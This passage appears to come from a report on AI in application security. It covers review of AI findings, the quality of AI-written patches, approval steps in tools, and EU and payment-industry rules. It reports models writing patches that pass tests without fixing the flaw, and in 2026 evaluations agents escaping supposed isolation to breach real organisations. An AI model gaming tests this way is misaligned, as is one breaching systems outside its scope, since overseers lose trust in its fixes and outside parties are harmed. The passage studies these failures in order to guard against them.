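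Most of the analysts wanted models to err on the side of false positives and leave the final check to people. This makes sense for a single alert, since a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm. But over a whole day it gives analysts more to read, and they had named heavy workloads as a cause of poor checking.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then observed 14 of them doing a programming task with an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. The developers reviewed code that the assistant had written, not security findings, and the task descriptions did not mention security.

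Only two of the 14 caught a security problem in the resulting code. One had asked for a page where users could update their profiles, and noticed that the code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could have changed another person's profile by sending that person's identifier. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it raised one he had not thought of. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

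This happened minutes after an interview about security, so the developers had good reason to be thinking about it. The paper reports in one place that none of them mentioned security in their first request to the assistant, and in another that 12 of the 14 didn't. One participant said he would not have accepted the same result at work, so the low stakes may partly explain the inattention. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show that the assistant caused the inattention, but it does show that developers can know about a danger and still not look for it.

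Neither study followed people for months, so the evidence that attention fades with use is indirect. That evidence is consistent with Skitka's experiment, in which students missed problems that their automated aid had not flagged. Bappy and colleagues also cite a more recent experiment in which Serafini and colleagues gave developers manipulated ChatGPT answers. The developers often trusted the insecure suggestions, but security prompts and guidelines reduced their use of insecure code.

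Thurner and colleagues suggest an experiment that would be more directly relevant to reviewers. Junior and senior analysts would judge alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, and the researchers would vary the model's reasoning, sources and stated confidence.

### What each remedy catches and costs

The participants in security operations suggested that a second person or model check important output, but the study did not test whether this works. The table shows the estimated time four remedies would take for the team in the earlier example, after machine checks have reduced its findings to 18 a day. The two reviewers then need six hours for ordinary review and have six hours left.

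| Remedy | What it can catch | Daily cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time for riskier findings | Mistakes about the most harmful flaws | None, if other findings get less time | Serious flaws with a low rating |
| Planted findings with known answers | Reviewers who accept wrong verdicts | 20 minutes for one finding, plus preparation | Small lapses, and flaws that no tool reported |
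| Sampling dismissed findings | A filter that discards many real flaws | Two hours for six findings | Most flaws, if the filter loses only a few |
| A second reviewer | Mistakes that only one reviewer makes | Six hours for all 18 findings | Mistakes that both reviewers make |

Sorting by risk is the only remedy that needs no extra time. The team could spend 40 minutes on each of the six most serious findings and 10 minutes on each of the other 12, for the same total of six hours. This works only if serious flaws are rarely rated too low. A tool that looks for flaws tends to rate them too high, which wastes time but makes its low ratings fairly safe. A filter that looks for reasons to dismiss alarms may rate serious flaws too low. Ratings based on location can also mislead. The shop's nightly program would probably rank low because nobody outside the company can open it, even though any customer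 can attack it by saving a delivery note.

curl has based its procedure on this kind of sorting. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low and medium flaws in public, where anyone can help judge and fix them, and to report only high and critical ones privately. The team could quickly tell that more than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. Stenberg says that it is practically unheard of for a reporter to understate a flaw. Attackers, however, get slightly more time to exploit the flaws that the project discusses in public.

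Planted findings measure whether reviewers are still paying attention. A team could take an old, confirmed flaw and attach a convincing but false explanation of why the code is safe, then see whether the reviewer closes it. Someone has to keep track of these findings so that developers don't waste time on them. If the team planted one each working day, it would have 20 results after a month. If the reviewers got 16 right, their true success rate could be from about 56% to 94%, so a month of results reveals only serious problems. Planted findings also don't test whether people notice flaws that no tool reported. To test that, the team would have to put a flaw into a test copy of the code and ask for a general review.

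Sampling dismissed findings tests the filter rather than the reviewers. As the earlier calculation for 857 dismissed alarms showed, sampling is much better at detecting a bad filter than at finding the few real flaws that a good filter wrongly dismisses.

Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected, because both reviewers can make the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses 10% of real flaws and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only 1%. But if 6% of the flaws come with an explanation that would fool either reviewer, they will both miss at least 6%. The second reviewer is therefore most useful if she records her own verdict before seeing the first reviewer's decision or the tool's argument. Each reviewer may also be less careful because she expects the other to catch any mistakes, much as analysts feel less responsible when they share a decision with an AI system.

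The team would have time to combine these. After six hours of ordinary review, it could spend two hours on six dismissed findings, two hours on a second review of the six most serious findings, and 20 minutes on a planted finding. That would leave an hour and 40 minutes to handle extra findings on busy days.

### Is reviewing every finding realistic?

As Stenberg points out, an almost unlimited number of people can search a project for flaws, while only a few maintainers can deal with the reports. AI makes this imbalance worse because it takes very little effort to produce another finding, but a person still has to spend time reviewing it. If the team's 60 findings a day doubled to 120, the same machine checks would leave 36 for the two reviewers, who would again have no time to spare. Under that pressure, people will probably keep marking findings as reviewed without looking properly. The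 records will then show human oversight that didn't take place, which may be worse than findings that everyone knows are unreviewed.

Waiting for a person can also do harm, since attackers have access to similar tools. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues considered a delayed response riskier than an occasional mistake. If a model wrongly locks someone's account, an administrator can unlock it the next day. The security chiefs in the study regarded automating responses as essential because there were so many alerts, and one, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated part of its response.

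These are good arguments against spending 20 minutes on every finding, but they don't justify leaving people out of the decision to dismiss serious ones. A wrongly locked account soon produces a complaint, but if a filter wrongly closes the order-page finding, nobody complains until an attacker has copied the customers' addresses. A person can still decide which types of finding are safe to close automatically, and check samples of the closed findings.

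Rejecting all AI-assisted reports would also have been a mistake for curl. If the project had started ignoring them in the spring, as Stenberg says many people tell him to do, it would have ignored the September report of a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. The same scanner later produced the 45 reports in which the team found nothing above low severity, so the team could not have used the tool's name to tell which report needed urgent attention.

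A company that runs its own scanner can limit findings to what its reviewers can handle, for example by scanning the most exposed parts of its software first. An open-source project can't control how many strangers scan its code. It can ask them for better evidence, share the work in public or stop accepting reports for a while, but someone still has to pay for the reviewers. curl, which has perhaps thirty billion installations, promised paying customers that it would continue to support them during its July pause, but no new customers signed up.

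## Fixes written by AI and permission to act

After an engineer confirms a flaw, the next step is to fix it, and many tools that find flaws now offer to write the fix too. A wrong fix can do more harm than a wrong finding because it changes working software. Limits on what a tool may do without approval therefore matter more at this step than at any earlier one.

### From finding to merged fix

For the shop's order page, the tool receives the finding, the surrounding code and the malicious reference that exposed every order. It returns a patch, which is a set of proposed changes to the code. A good patch for this flaw is short, because it only has to replace the pasted text with a placeholder:

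`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE ref = ?`

Many tools then test their own patches. According to Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs*, CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing flaws, applies its patch to a copy of the code in a sandbox, builds the copy and runs the project's tests. It then repeats the proof-of-concept attack to confirm that the attack no longer works.

Next, a person reviews the patch, usually as a pull request, which is a request for the project's developers to add a change to the shared code. If she approves it, the developers merge it into the main version and retest, because someone else may have changed the same page in the meantime. Customers are safe only once the shop installs the new version on its live server.

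A bad patch can pass all the automated tests. Suppose the tool leaves the query unchanged and makes the search form reject any reference that contains a quotation mark. The malicious reference now returns nothing, and AB123 still works. But the shop's confirmation emails contain a link that includes the order reference and runs the same query without going through the form. An attacker who edits the link can still get every customer's address. The placeholder would have prevented the attack through either the form or the link, because both use that query.

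A patch can also remove a flaw by breaking something customers need. For the delivery list, a tool might make the nightly program skip any order whose note contains anything except letters, numbers and spaces. This stops the attack, and a test with the note "leave with neighbour" passes. But a customer who wrote "don't ring the bell" gets no parcel, because the program skips the order when it finds the apostrophe.

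Reviewers usually see a patch as a diff, a list of the lines it adds and removes. The diff for the delivery list contains the strict new rule, so a reviewer can ask what customers write in their notes. The diff for the order page doesn't show the emailed link, because the patch didn't change that code. To find this second route, the reviewer has to search for everything else that reaches the query, which is easy to skip when the tests have passed.

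### How often the fixes are right

Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study of how often bad AI-written patches pass a simple test. The researchers took 112 real security bugs from 84 open-source projects and ran the AI's patch for each bug against the tests that the maintainers had added with their own fix. Patches from Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model they tried, stopped the crash for about 90% of the bugs but passed the maintainers' tests for only about 61%.

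For the 112 bugs, roughly 101 patches stopped the crash, but 33 of those failed the maintainers' tests. One AI-style patch for PHP, a programming language, threw an error whenever the inputs looked unusual. This stopped the crash but broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. The patch passed PHP's existing tests, and only the test written for the real fix revealed the problem. The researchers call a patch that only blocks the path to the crash "strictly worse than no fix at all", because people stop looking for a flaw they believe is gone.

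The 61% depends on the test conditions. Telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points, so a team that sets up its tools well may get better results. The benchmark also marked a correct fix as a failure because the agent's own test clashed with the maintainers' test file. Other benchmarks may overstate success rates. An agent with web search fetched the real fix within its first four tool calls, which it could not do for a flaw nobody had fixed.

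Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, of the password-manager company 1Password, used a stricter standard in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and caused no erroneous change in the program's behaviour. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complex flaws, and both had a low success rate. The models often closed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause. The title of Bressers's (2026) interview with Hoodlet, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, puts the failure rate at half.

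Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, add new flaws or hide old ones than to fix known ones. Six flaws are too few to support so broad a conclusion. They chose difficult flaws and deliberately varied how correct and complete the information in the prompts was, so their success rate doesn't apply to routine fixes such as adding a placeholder. But both of the shop's bad patches resemble failures they found in capable models.

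Earlier results were mostly lower. Kholoosi and colleagues cite older research models that repaired 33 to 45% of flaws, which was considered high accuracy at the time. Microsoft developers found only a quarter of DeepVulGuard's fixes useful. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge did better, together patching most of the planted flaws they found. These tests used different flaws and standards, so they can't show how fast the tools have improved.

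The makers' own figures are less helpful because they are mostly counts. In *Introducing CodeMender*, Popa and Flynn (2025) report that open-source projects had accepted 72 of the agent's security fixes in six months. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, but Popa and Flynn do not say how many patches the researchers or the projects rejected, so the 72 fixes could come from 80 attempts or from 800. When OpenAI launched Codex Security in March 2026, it reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings from a month of scanning, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Codex Security Scanned 1.2 Million Commits and Found 10,561 High-Severity Issues* (2026). Those figures do not measure the quality of the proposed fixes.

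### When a model obeys a false alarm

All these tests gave the model a real flaw to fix, but a tool that acts on a static analyser's findings will also receive false positives. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) found that models can damage a program by acting on false positives. The study, from November 2026, had three models write new Python programs, so it tests how models respond to warnings rather than how well they patch existing code.

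The researchers ran Semgrep, a static analyser, after every line that a model wrote. When Semgrep flagged a line, their software deleted that line and everything after it, added the warning and a recommendation to the model's instructions, and let the model continue. The researchers instructed the model to follow the recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task.

One set of tasks asked for web servers that other computers could reach, which requires listening on the address 0.0.0.0. Semgrep warns about this setting because a developer might expose a program to the network by accident, but these tasks required it. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, and two of the three models removed it every time. A server changed to satisfy the warning typically accepts connections only from its own machine, and the fault may go unnoticed until someone deploys the program.

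The security results still seemed to improve, but many of the attacks failed only because nothing could connect to the server. With one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of applications that the researchers' attacks could exploit fell from 32% to 22%. The share of applications that worked also fell, from 66% to 48%, and the share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 39% to 29%.

The false alarms in Liu and Gao's study did much less harm, but their models only had to judge code and could disprove an alarm by finding the supposedly missing check. Semgrep's alarm was accurate about the code, because the server did accept outside connections. It was wrong only in treating this as a problem, and the task description showed that it wasn't one. A model writing code can also make an alarm disappear without deciding whether it is justified.

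Acting on some false alarms is harmless. If an agent "fixed" the shop's page-number finding by adding a placeholder, the page would work as before. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alarms that conflict with a program's purpose before the model sees them, because telling the model to ignore them was not enough. They also suggest that future tools could require a model to either fix each finding or justify the flagged behaviour.

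Their results show a risk in using the same analyser to check a fix. Four methods of guiding the three models gave 12 comparisons on tasks chosen to trigger alarms. The share of working programs without alarms rose significantly in all 12, but a separate judge confirmed a significant gain in working, secure programs in only two. The exact number is uncertain because the judge was a language model and the two experts who checked it agreed with each other on only 66% of a sample, but the gap is still too large to ignore.

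The study tested small and medium-sized models without an agent's tools, and the researchers acknowledge that agents may react differently. Guidance also helped in some cases, raising DeepSeek's share of working, secure programs on the same tasks from 52.5% to 64.4%.

### Where the tools ask for approval

The main commercial tools leave the decision to merge a fix with a person, but they ask for approval at different points.

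| Tool | What it can do before a person approves the fix | What the person approves |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot Autofix | Write one suggested fix | Applying the fix |
| GitHub agentic autofix | Explore the code, write and test a fix, open a pull request | Merging the pull request |
| Google CodeMender | Write a patch and test it in a sandbox | Each change to a file, by default, and then adding the patch to the shared code |
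| OpenAI Codex Security | Write a patch | Opening a pull request, then merging it |
| Anthropic Claude Security | Write a patch and put it on a separate branch of the code | Merging the branch |

When GitHub introduced autofix, developers could accept, edit or dismiss each suggestion, according to *Found means fixed* (2024). GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* describes a newer agentic version that does more before human review. It reads beyond the affected file, revises its fix and can check it by rerunning the CodeQL analyser. GitHub warns that this check can't confirm fixes for alerts from a team's custom rules. Even for standard rules, the absence of alerts is weak evidence that the code is secure, as Lunghi and colleagues found. In *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, Microsoft tells users to review and test the agent's code before merging it.

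OpenAI states that Codex Security does not apply patches automatically. It recommends reviewing them as usual and running Codex Code Review on them. This check may catch mistakes, but a model from the same company could have the same weaknesses as the one that wrote the patch. Anthropic's *Claude Security* states that nothing ships without the user's approval, and Anthropic warns users to review every patch because Claude can make mistakes.

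Google's position is less settled. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) write in *Now in preview* that developers manually review and approve CodeMender's patches before any code enters the repository. By default, CodeMender also requires approval before it writes to each file on the developer's machine, but Google Cloud documents a setting that turns this requirement off. A developer who uses this setting can still inspect the diff before committing the change. But if a company's automated pipeline runs CodeMender with the requirement off and commits the result, nobody may see the patch until much later.

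Google also sends CodeMender's patches to open-source projects through OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), Google engineers review the proposed patches only during the beta phase, after which maintainers will have to review them. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many maintainers have received AI patches that took more effort to review than they were worth. Google withholds patches from projects that restrict AI code, and any project can opt out.

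An approval step guarantees only that someone agreed to the change. The reviewer may have read the diff and searched for other code paths that reach the query, or may have approved the change after seeing only that the tests passed.

### Four levels of permission

A team can give a tool more freedom in stages. At first, the tool only makes suggestions. OpenAI advises teams that automate Codex security reviews to start with advisory comments. The more damage a mistake could do before a person notices it, the more evidence the team needs to give the tool that freedom.

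| Permission | What a mistake could do in the shop | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a fix | Waste a developer's time or mislead her | A trial in which the suggestions save more time than they cost |
| Open a pull request | Fill the review queue with plausible but bad patches | A record of how many patches reviewers accept, and how many they later regret |
| Merge low-risk changes | Break the delivery list, or close a finding while the flaw remains | Hundreds of reviewed patches of the same kind, strong tests and a quick way to undo a change |
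| Act on live systems | Take the shop offline, or attack a system that belongs to someone else | A long record on test copies, limits that the tool cannot cross, and a person who can stop it |

To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of a tool's patches are bad, a team needs to carefully review about 300 in a row without finding a bad one. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no bad patches among *n* would be 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which falls below 5% at 299 patches. At five patches a week, that takes more than a year. If the team can accept a rate of 5%, 59 patches are enough.

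The record has to concern the same kind of change, because tools are much better at some fixes than others. Lunghi and colleagues found that models did best when they could swap one component for another, such as a safer program for reading XML files, and often struggled when they had to restructure the code around the flaw. For an alarm about `eval`, a command that runs text as code, DeepSeek removed the problem and kept the program working and secure in 21 of 33 cases, and broke no working programs. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 2 of 63 cases and broke 23 working programs.

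A change that is low-risk with one model may be dangerous with another, so a team should collect new evidence when the vendor replaces the model. Waiting another year after every update would make automatic merging useless in practice. A reasonable compromise is to run the new model on all the old test cases and have people review its patches again for a while.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. In Lunghi and colleagues' study, changing the network setting, a single address, made the whole server unreachable. A better guide is how soon someone would notice a mistake. If a patch stops the order page from loading, customers will complain within minutes and the shop can restore the old version, but if it leaves the emailed link open, nobody will complain until an attacker has used it.

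### Should any fixes merge automatically?

The main argument for automatic merging is that attackers can exploit a known flaw before its owners have fixed it. In Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*, Clemens Viernickel of Google says that finding a flaw takes minutes to days, but developing, testing and approving a patch takes 20 to 70 days. Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, and in open-source projects they can read a published fix and work out what it repairs. If a tested patch waits three weeks because the only reviewer is busy, the software stays vulnerable for those three weeks.

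Google sells a tool that shortens this delay. Viernickel's figure also combines several steps, so it doesn't show how much time approval takes, which is the only part automatic merging would remove. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports estimates by the security company Tuskira for flaws in open-source components that other companies use. Companies commonly spend two to six weeks checking an available fix before installing it, and it takes three to five months to get from the private report to the installed fix. Even if the maintainers merged every patch the same day, most of that delay would remain.

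Companies have reasons to check fixes before installing them. Tuskira points out that a fix for a memory error can change a program's timing, and that a stricter check can reject inputs that used to work, like the delivery note with an apostrophe. If the component's maintainers had merged the patch without review, the companies' own checks would matter even more.

The error rate is the stronger argument against automatic merging. In the Northwestern study, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' tests. A project that merged every patch whenever the proof of concept stopped working would merge these too and mark the findings as fixed. While a finding is open, the team at least knows where the flaw is and can watch for attacks.

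Attackers are known to exploit only about 1% of the flaws that receive CVE records, so speed also matters for fewer flaws than the argument suggests. A team can't know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, but Tuskira suggests asking whether the vulnerable code runs on a live system, who can reach it, whether there are signs of an attack, and whether existing defences would block one. The team can then decide whether the fix is an emergency, can go out in stages or can wait.

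In an emergency, the shop could switch off order lookup for an afternoon while an engineer reviews the patch. This inconveniences customers, but it closes both routes to the query and is easy to reverse. A hospital or a payment company may find it harder to switch off a service, and an unreviewed patch could be the smaller risk for them.

On the current evidence, automatic merging makes sense for a few kinds of simple replacement in well-tested code, if the team has a long record with the same tool and can quickly undo a mistake. A person should still approve fixes to access rules, payments or input validation, even where no law requires it, because the tests for that kind of code usually cover only the cases somebody thought of.

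### Agents that test live systems

An agent that tests a running system can cause harm without changing any code. Before a human penetration test, the tester and the owner agree on a scope, the list of systems the tester may attack. An agent needs the same limits, and events in 2026 showed what can happen when they fail.

In July, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).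 The Stack's *Google joins AI vulnerability fight with code fixing agent*, which covers CodeMender's release to companies, also mentions the attacks by OpenAI's agents.

These tests measured the models' hacking abilities, unlike a company's routine scan of its own website. But a company that runs an agent on a test copy of its site depends on the same kind of boundary. If the shop's test copy still holds the password for the live database, an agent that tries a malicious delivery note could damage real orders while doing exactly what the engineer asked.

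A written instruction is not enough to keep an agent within scope. Lunghi and colleagues' models had a clear instruction to put the task first and still nearly always removed the network setting. The surrounding system has to enforce the scope, for example by blocking network connections to everything outside the test and by giving the agent no passwords that work elsewhere. The agent then can't reach another organisation even if it misunderstands or ignores its instructions.

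Toolmakers are adding limits of this kind. Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Google gave companies the option of running CodeMender's simulated attacks in a sandbox or an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the real one. Google also added human checks before the agent writes files or runs commands, according to the same article. However, the person running the tool can switch the sandbox off with an option that Google Cloud documents.

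A company can take that choice away from individual users by running the agent only on machines that cannot reach live systems. It also has to test this isolation before each exercise, because the people running the 2026 evaluations mistakenly believed their agents were isolated.

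## Rules, standards and responsibility for decisions

Five sets of rules are most directly relevant to AI in application security, and none of them requires a person to read every finding. Two are EU laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes guidance on secure development, and the Linux kernel project sets conditions for the code it accepts.

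| Rule | Whom it binds | Since when |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Businesses that handle card data, through their contracts | All requirements since 31 March 2025 |
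| NIST SP 800-218A | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Published in July 2024 |
| Linux kernel rule on AI assistance | Anyone who submits code to the kernel | Early 2026 |

### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to act on.

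Skitka's experiment suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy on its own. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system. A provider can display warnings, but it can't control how many findings a customer's engineer has to judge in a morning.

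These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

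### Why most security tools probably fall outside the high-risk class

A tool that searches an online shop's code for flaws is not among the listed uses. The closest is critical infrastructure, where the Act covers AI safety components, such as those that monitor water pressure. Recital 55 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*) excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding themselves, and this one concerns only critical infrastructure.

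Draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page illustrate which systems are high-risk. A system that monitors an electricity grid's communication network for intruders and alerts security staff is not high-risk, but one that detects anomalies in the grid's operating data to support shutdown decisions is. The two might use very similar models, but they have different purposes.

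AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product. According to Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*, an earlier Commission document indicated that AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices would fall into this class. The Omnibus has since narrowed the definition to components that protect people's health and safety or property, but the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu still includes any component whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. AI that runs inside an insulin pump and blocks attacks might therefore qualify. The case is much weaker for a scanner that reads the pump's code before release, because the scanner is not part of the pump.

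A security product could still be classed as high-risk if its vendor adds a feature that ranks developers by how many flaws they introduce, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that evaluate workers' performance. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do minor tasks, but this feature would not qualify under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). Scoring and ranking go beyond a "narrow procedural task", and a system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

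Companies that provide or use AI systems at work, including ordinary security tools, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Before the Omnibus weakened this duty, they had to ensure that this literacy was sufficient.

### What manufacturers must do about vulnerabilities

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that customers install and devices that connect to a network. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's final guidance, explains that the Act generally does not cover web applications that people use only through a browser, so the shop's website is probably exempt.

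If the shop published a phone app for looking up orders, the app would be a product under the Act. The order query on the shop's server would probably count as part of the product, because the app needs it to look up orders. The nightly delivery program probably wouldn't count as part of it. In an example from its March 2026 draft, the European Commission treats a bank's internal ledger as separate from its banking app because the two do not interact directly. The bank must still consider the risks the ledger creates for the app, and the shop would have to do the same for its delivery program.

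Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. The reporting duty also applies to products sold before 11 September 2026, including those the manufacturer no longer supports.

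The EU Cyber Resilience Act's duties on finding and fixing flaws start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They will also have to test the product regularly, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that repeating the same tests unchanged is not enough. The Act does not require a person to do the testing, so an AI scanner could do part of it.

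Manufacturers will also have to report flaws in third-party components to whoever maintains them, and share any fix they have written. This could send many more reports to projects such as curl, whose maintainers were already struggling with the volume. Under the guidance, a manufacturer need not report a flaw if it can confirm that the maintainers already know about it, which should reduce the problem a little.

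### When does a company know what its tool has found?

The 24-hour deadline starts when the manufacturer becomes aware. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the guidance defines this as the point when, after an initial assessment, the manufacturer is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe incident has compromised the product's security. Knowing about a flaw is not enough. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), from the security company Schutzwerk, cites the German cybersecurity agency's example of a published exploit that does not trigger the reporting duty because nobody has been seen using it.

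An unread finding about the app's order query therefore doesn't start the clock, because it reports a flaw, not an attack. The question is harder if an AI tool that reads the server's logs reports that a stranger has used the flaw to download thousands of orders.

Suppose the tool raises this alert at 18:00 on a Friday. An engineer opens it at 9:00 on Monday and confirms the attack by 11:00. If the shop is considered to have become aware when she confirmed it, the early warning is due at 11:00 on Tuesday. But the Commission, in its draft guidance, told manufacturers to assess a suspicious event immediately. If a regulator decided that an immediate check would have confirmed the attack by 20:00 on Friday, the warning would have been due at 20:00 on Saturday, 37 hours before anyone opened the alert.

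The draft refers only to an assessment by "the manufacturer", which leaves open whether a machine can make it. If the tool had also reproduced the flaw and matched it to the log entries, a regulator could argue that the company had reasonable certainty before any person did. The company could respond that an unread alert is only a suspicion. The guidance is not binding, so the Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the question. In the meantime, leaving alerts unread is a poor defence, because the expectation of an immediate assessment would mean little if companies could avoid it that way.

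From December 2027, products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, which will raise a similar question about flaws. A company whose scanner had reported a flaw months earlier would struggle to claim it was unknown. This could tempt companies to scan less, although the duty to test regularly should limit that.

The official reporting platform opened without a field for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide. Companies therefore need their own record of that time. In a separate article, Addleshaw Goddard advises them to decide in advance what counts as becoming aware and who makes that assessment.

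### Can an AI carry out a required code review?

PCI DSS applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Their contracts with banks and card companies require them to follow it. If the shop's own software handles card numbers, the shop must review it for vulnerabilities before release and correct any it finds (requirement 6.2.3). The review can be manual, automated or both, so an AI tool can in principle do it alone.

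Under requirement 6.2.3.1, if the shop chooses manual review, the reviewer must be someone other than the author and must know about code review and secure coding, and management must approve the result before release. An AI can't be this reviewer, because the requirement refers to individuals. But the standard has no matching condition for automated reviewers, so a model could apparently review code it had written itself. This is a gap, because the model may overlook the same mistake twice. Even when the review is automated, requirement 6.5.1 still requires authorised parties to approve each change to a live system.

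NIST's SP 800-218A supplements its general framework for secure development, SP 800-218, with advice for organisations that build AI models or put them into other software. Its purpose is narrower than discussions of AI and code review might suggest, but it does recommend checking all source code for vulnerabilities before use, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The general framework is more relevant to a team that uses AI to review code. It distinguishes code review, done by a person, from code analysis, done by tools, and lets each organisation choose one or both. It also recommends recording and triaging every issue found. A filter could follow that advice if it closed an analyser's alarms with a reason and kept them in the issue tracker, but not if it silently deleted them.

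The Linux kernel's documentation requires anyone who submits AI-generated code to review all of it and take full responsibility for it. Each change needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies the right to submit the code. AI tools may not add this line. An "Assisted-by" line should name the tool and model version. Maintainers can use the signature to find out whom to ask about a change, but they can't tell from it whether that person read the code.

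### A record that someone can audit

The kernel's two lines identify a person and a tool, but an auditor needs more to find out why a team made a wrong decision. Suppose the shop's filter wrongly closes the order-page finding, an engineer agrees, and four months later an attacker copies the customers' addresses. If the record contains only the word "closed", the shop learns little except that someone made a mistake. A useful record would contain the following.

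| Part of the record | Entry for the order-page finding | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and model version | The analyser and its rules, plus the filter's model, version and prompt | Which other verdicts came from the same setup |
| Evidence | The version of the code and the trace from search box to query, with no attempt to reproduce the flaw | That nobody had tested the claim |
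| Explanation shown | "The shop generates every reference, so visitors can't type one" | That opening the page would have disproved it |
| Reviewer | Her name, when she opened and closed the finding, and how many others were waiting | Whether she had time to check |
| Decision and reason | Closed as false, because "references are generated internally" | That she repeated the filter's reason without adding evidence |

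The shop can use this record to look for similar mistakes. If the same version of the filter closed 14 other findings because the shop "generates" some value, an engineer can reopen those 14 instead of everything the filter dismissed. This is possible only if the shop saved the model version, the prompt and the explanation.

The shop has to save the model's explanation at the time, because the model may write a different one if asked again. Software can fill in everything except the engineer's reason, so completing the record need not take her much longer than clicking "close". If the filter closes findings without review, the record should name the person who approved that arrangement.

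If the shop is in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives it 72 hours after learning of the leak to notify the data protection authority. That period did not begin when the shop dismissed the finding in the spring, because the leak had not happened yet. But the authority may ask whether the shop protected its customers' data properly, and the record will help to answer that, even if it shows that the shop did not.

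### Approvers without time or authority

A record like this can also make it easier to blame the wrong person. An engineer who can properly review 18 findings a day but receives 60 will approve some mistakes, and her name will be next to each one. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy association IAPP, the economic researcher Johannes Walter complains that people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI.

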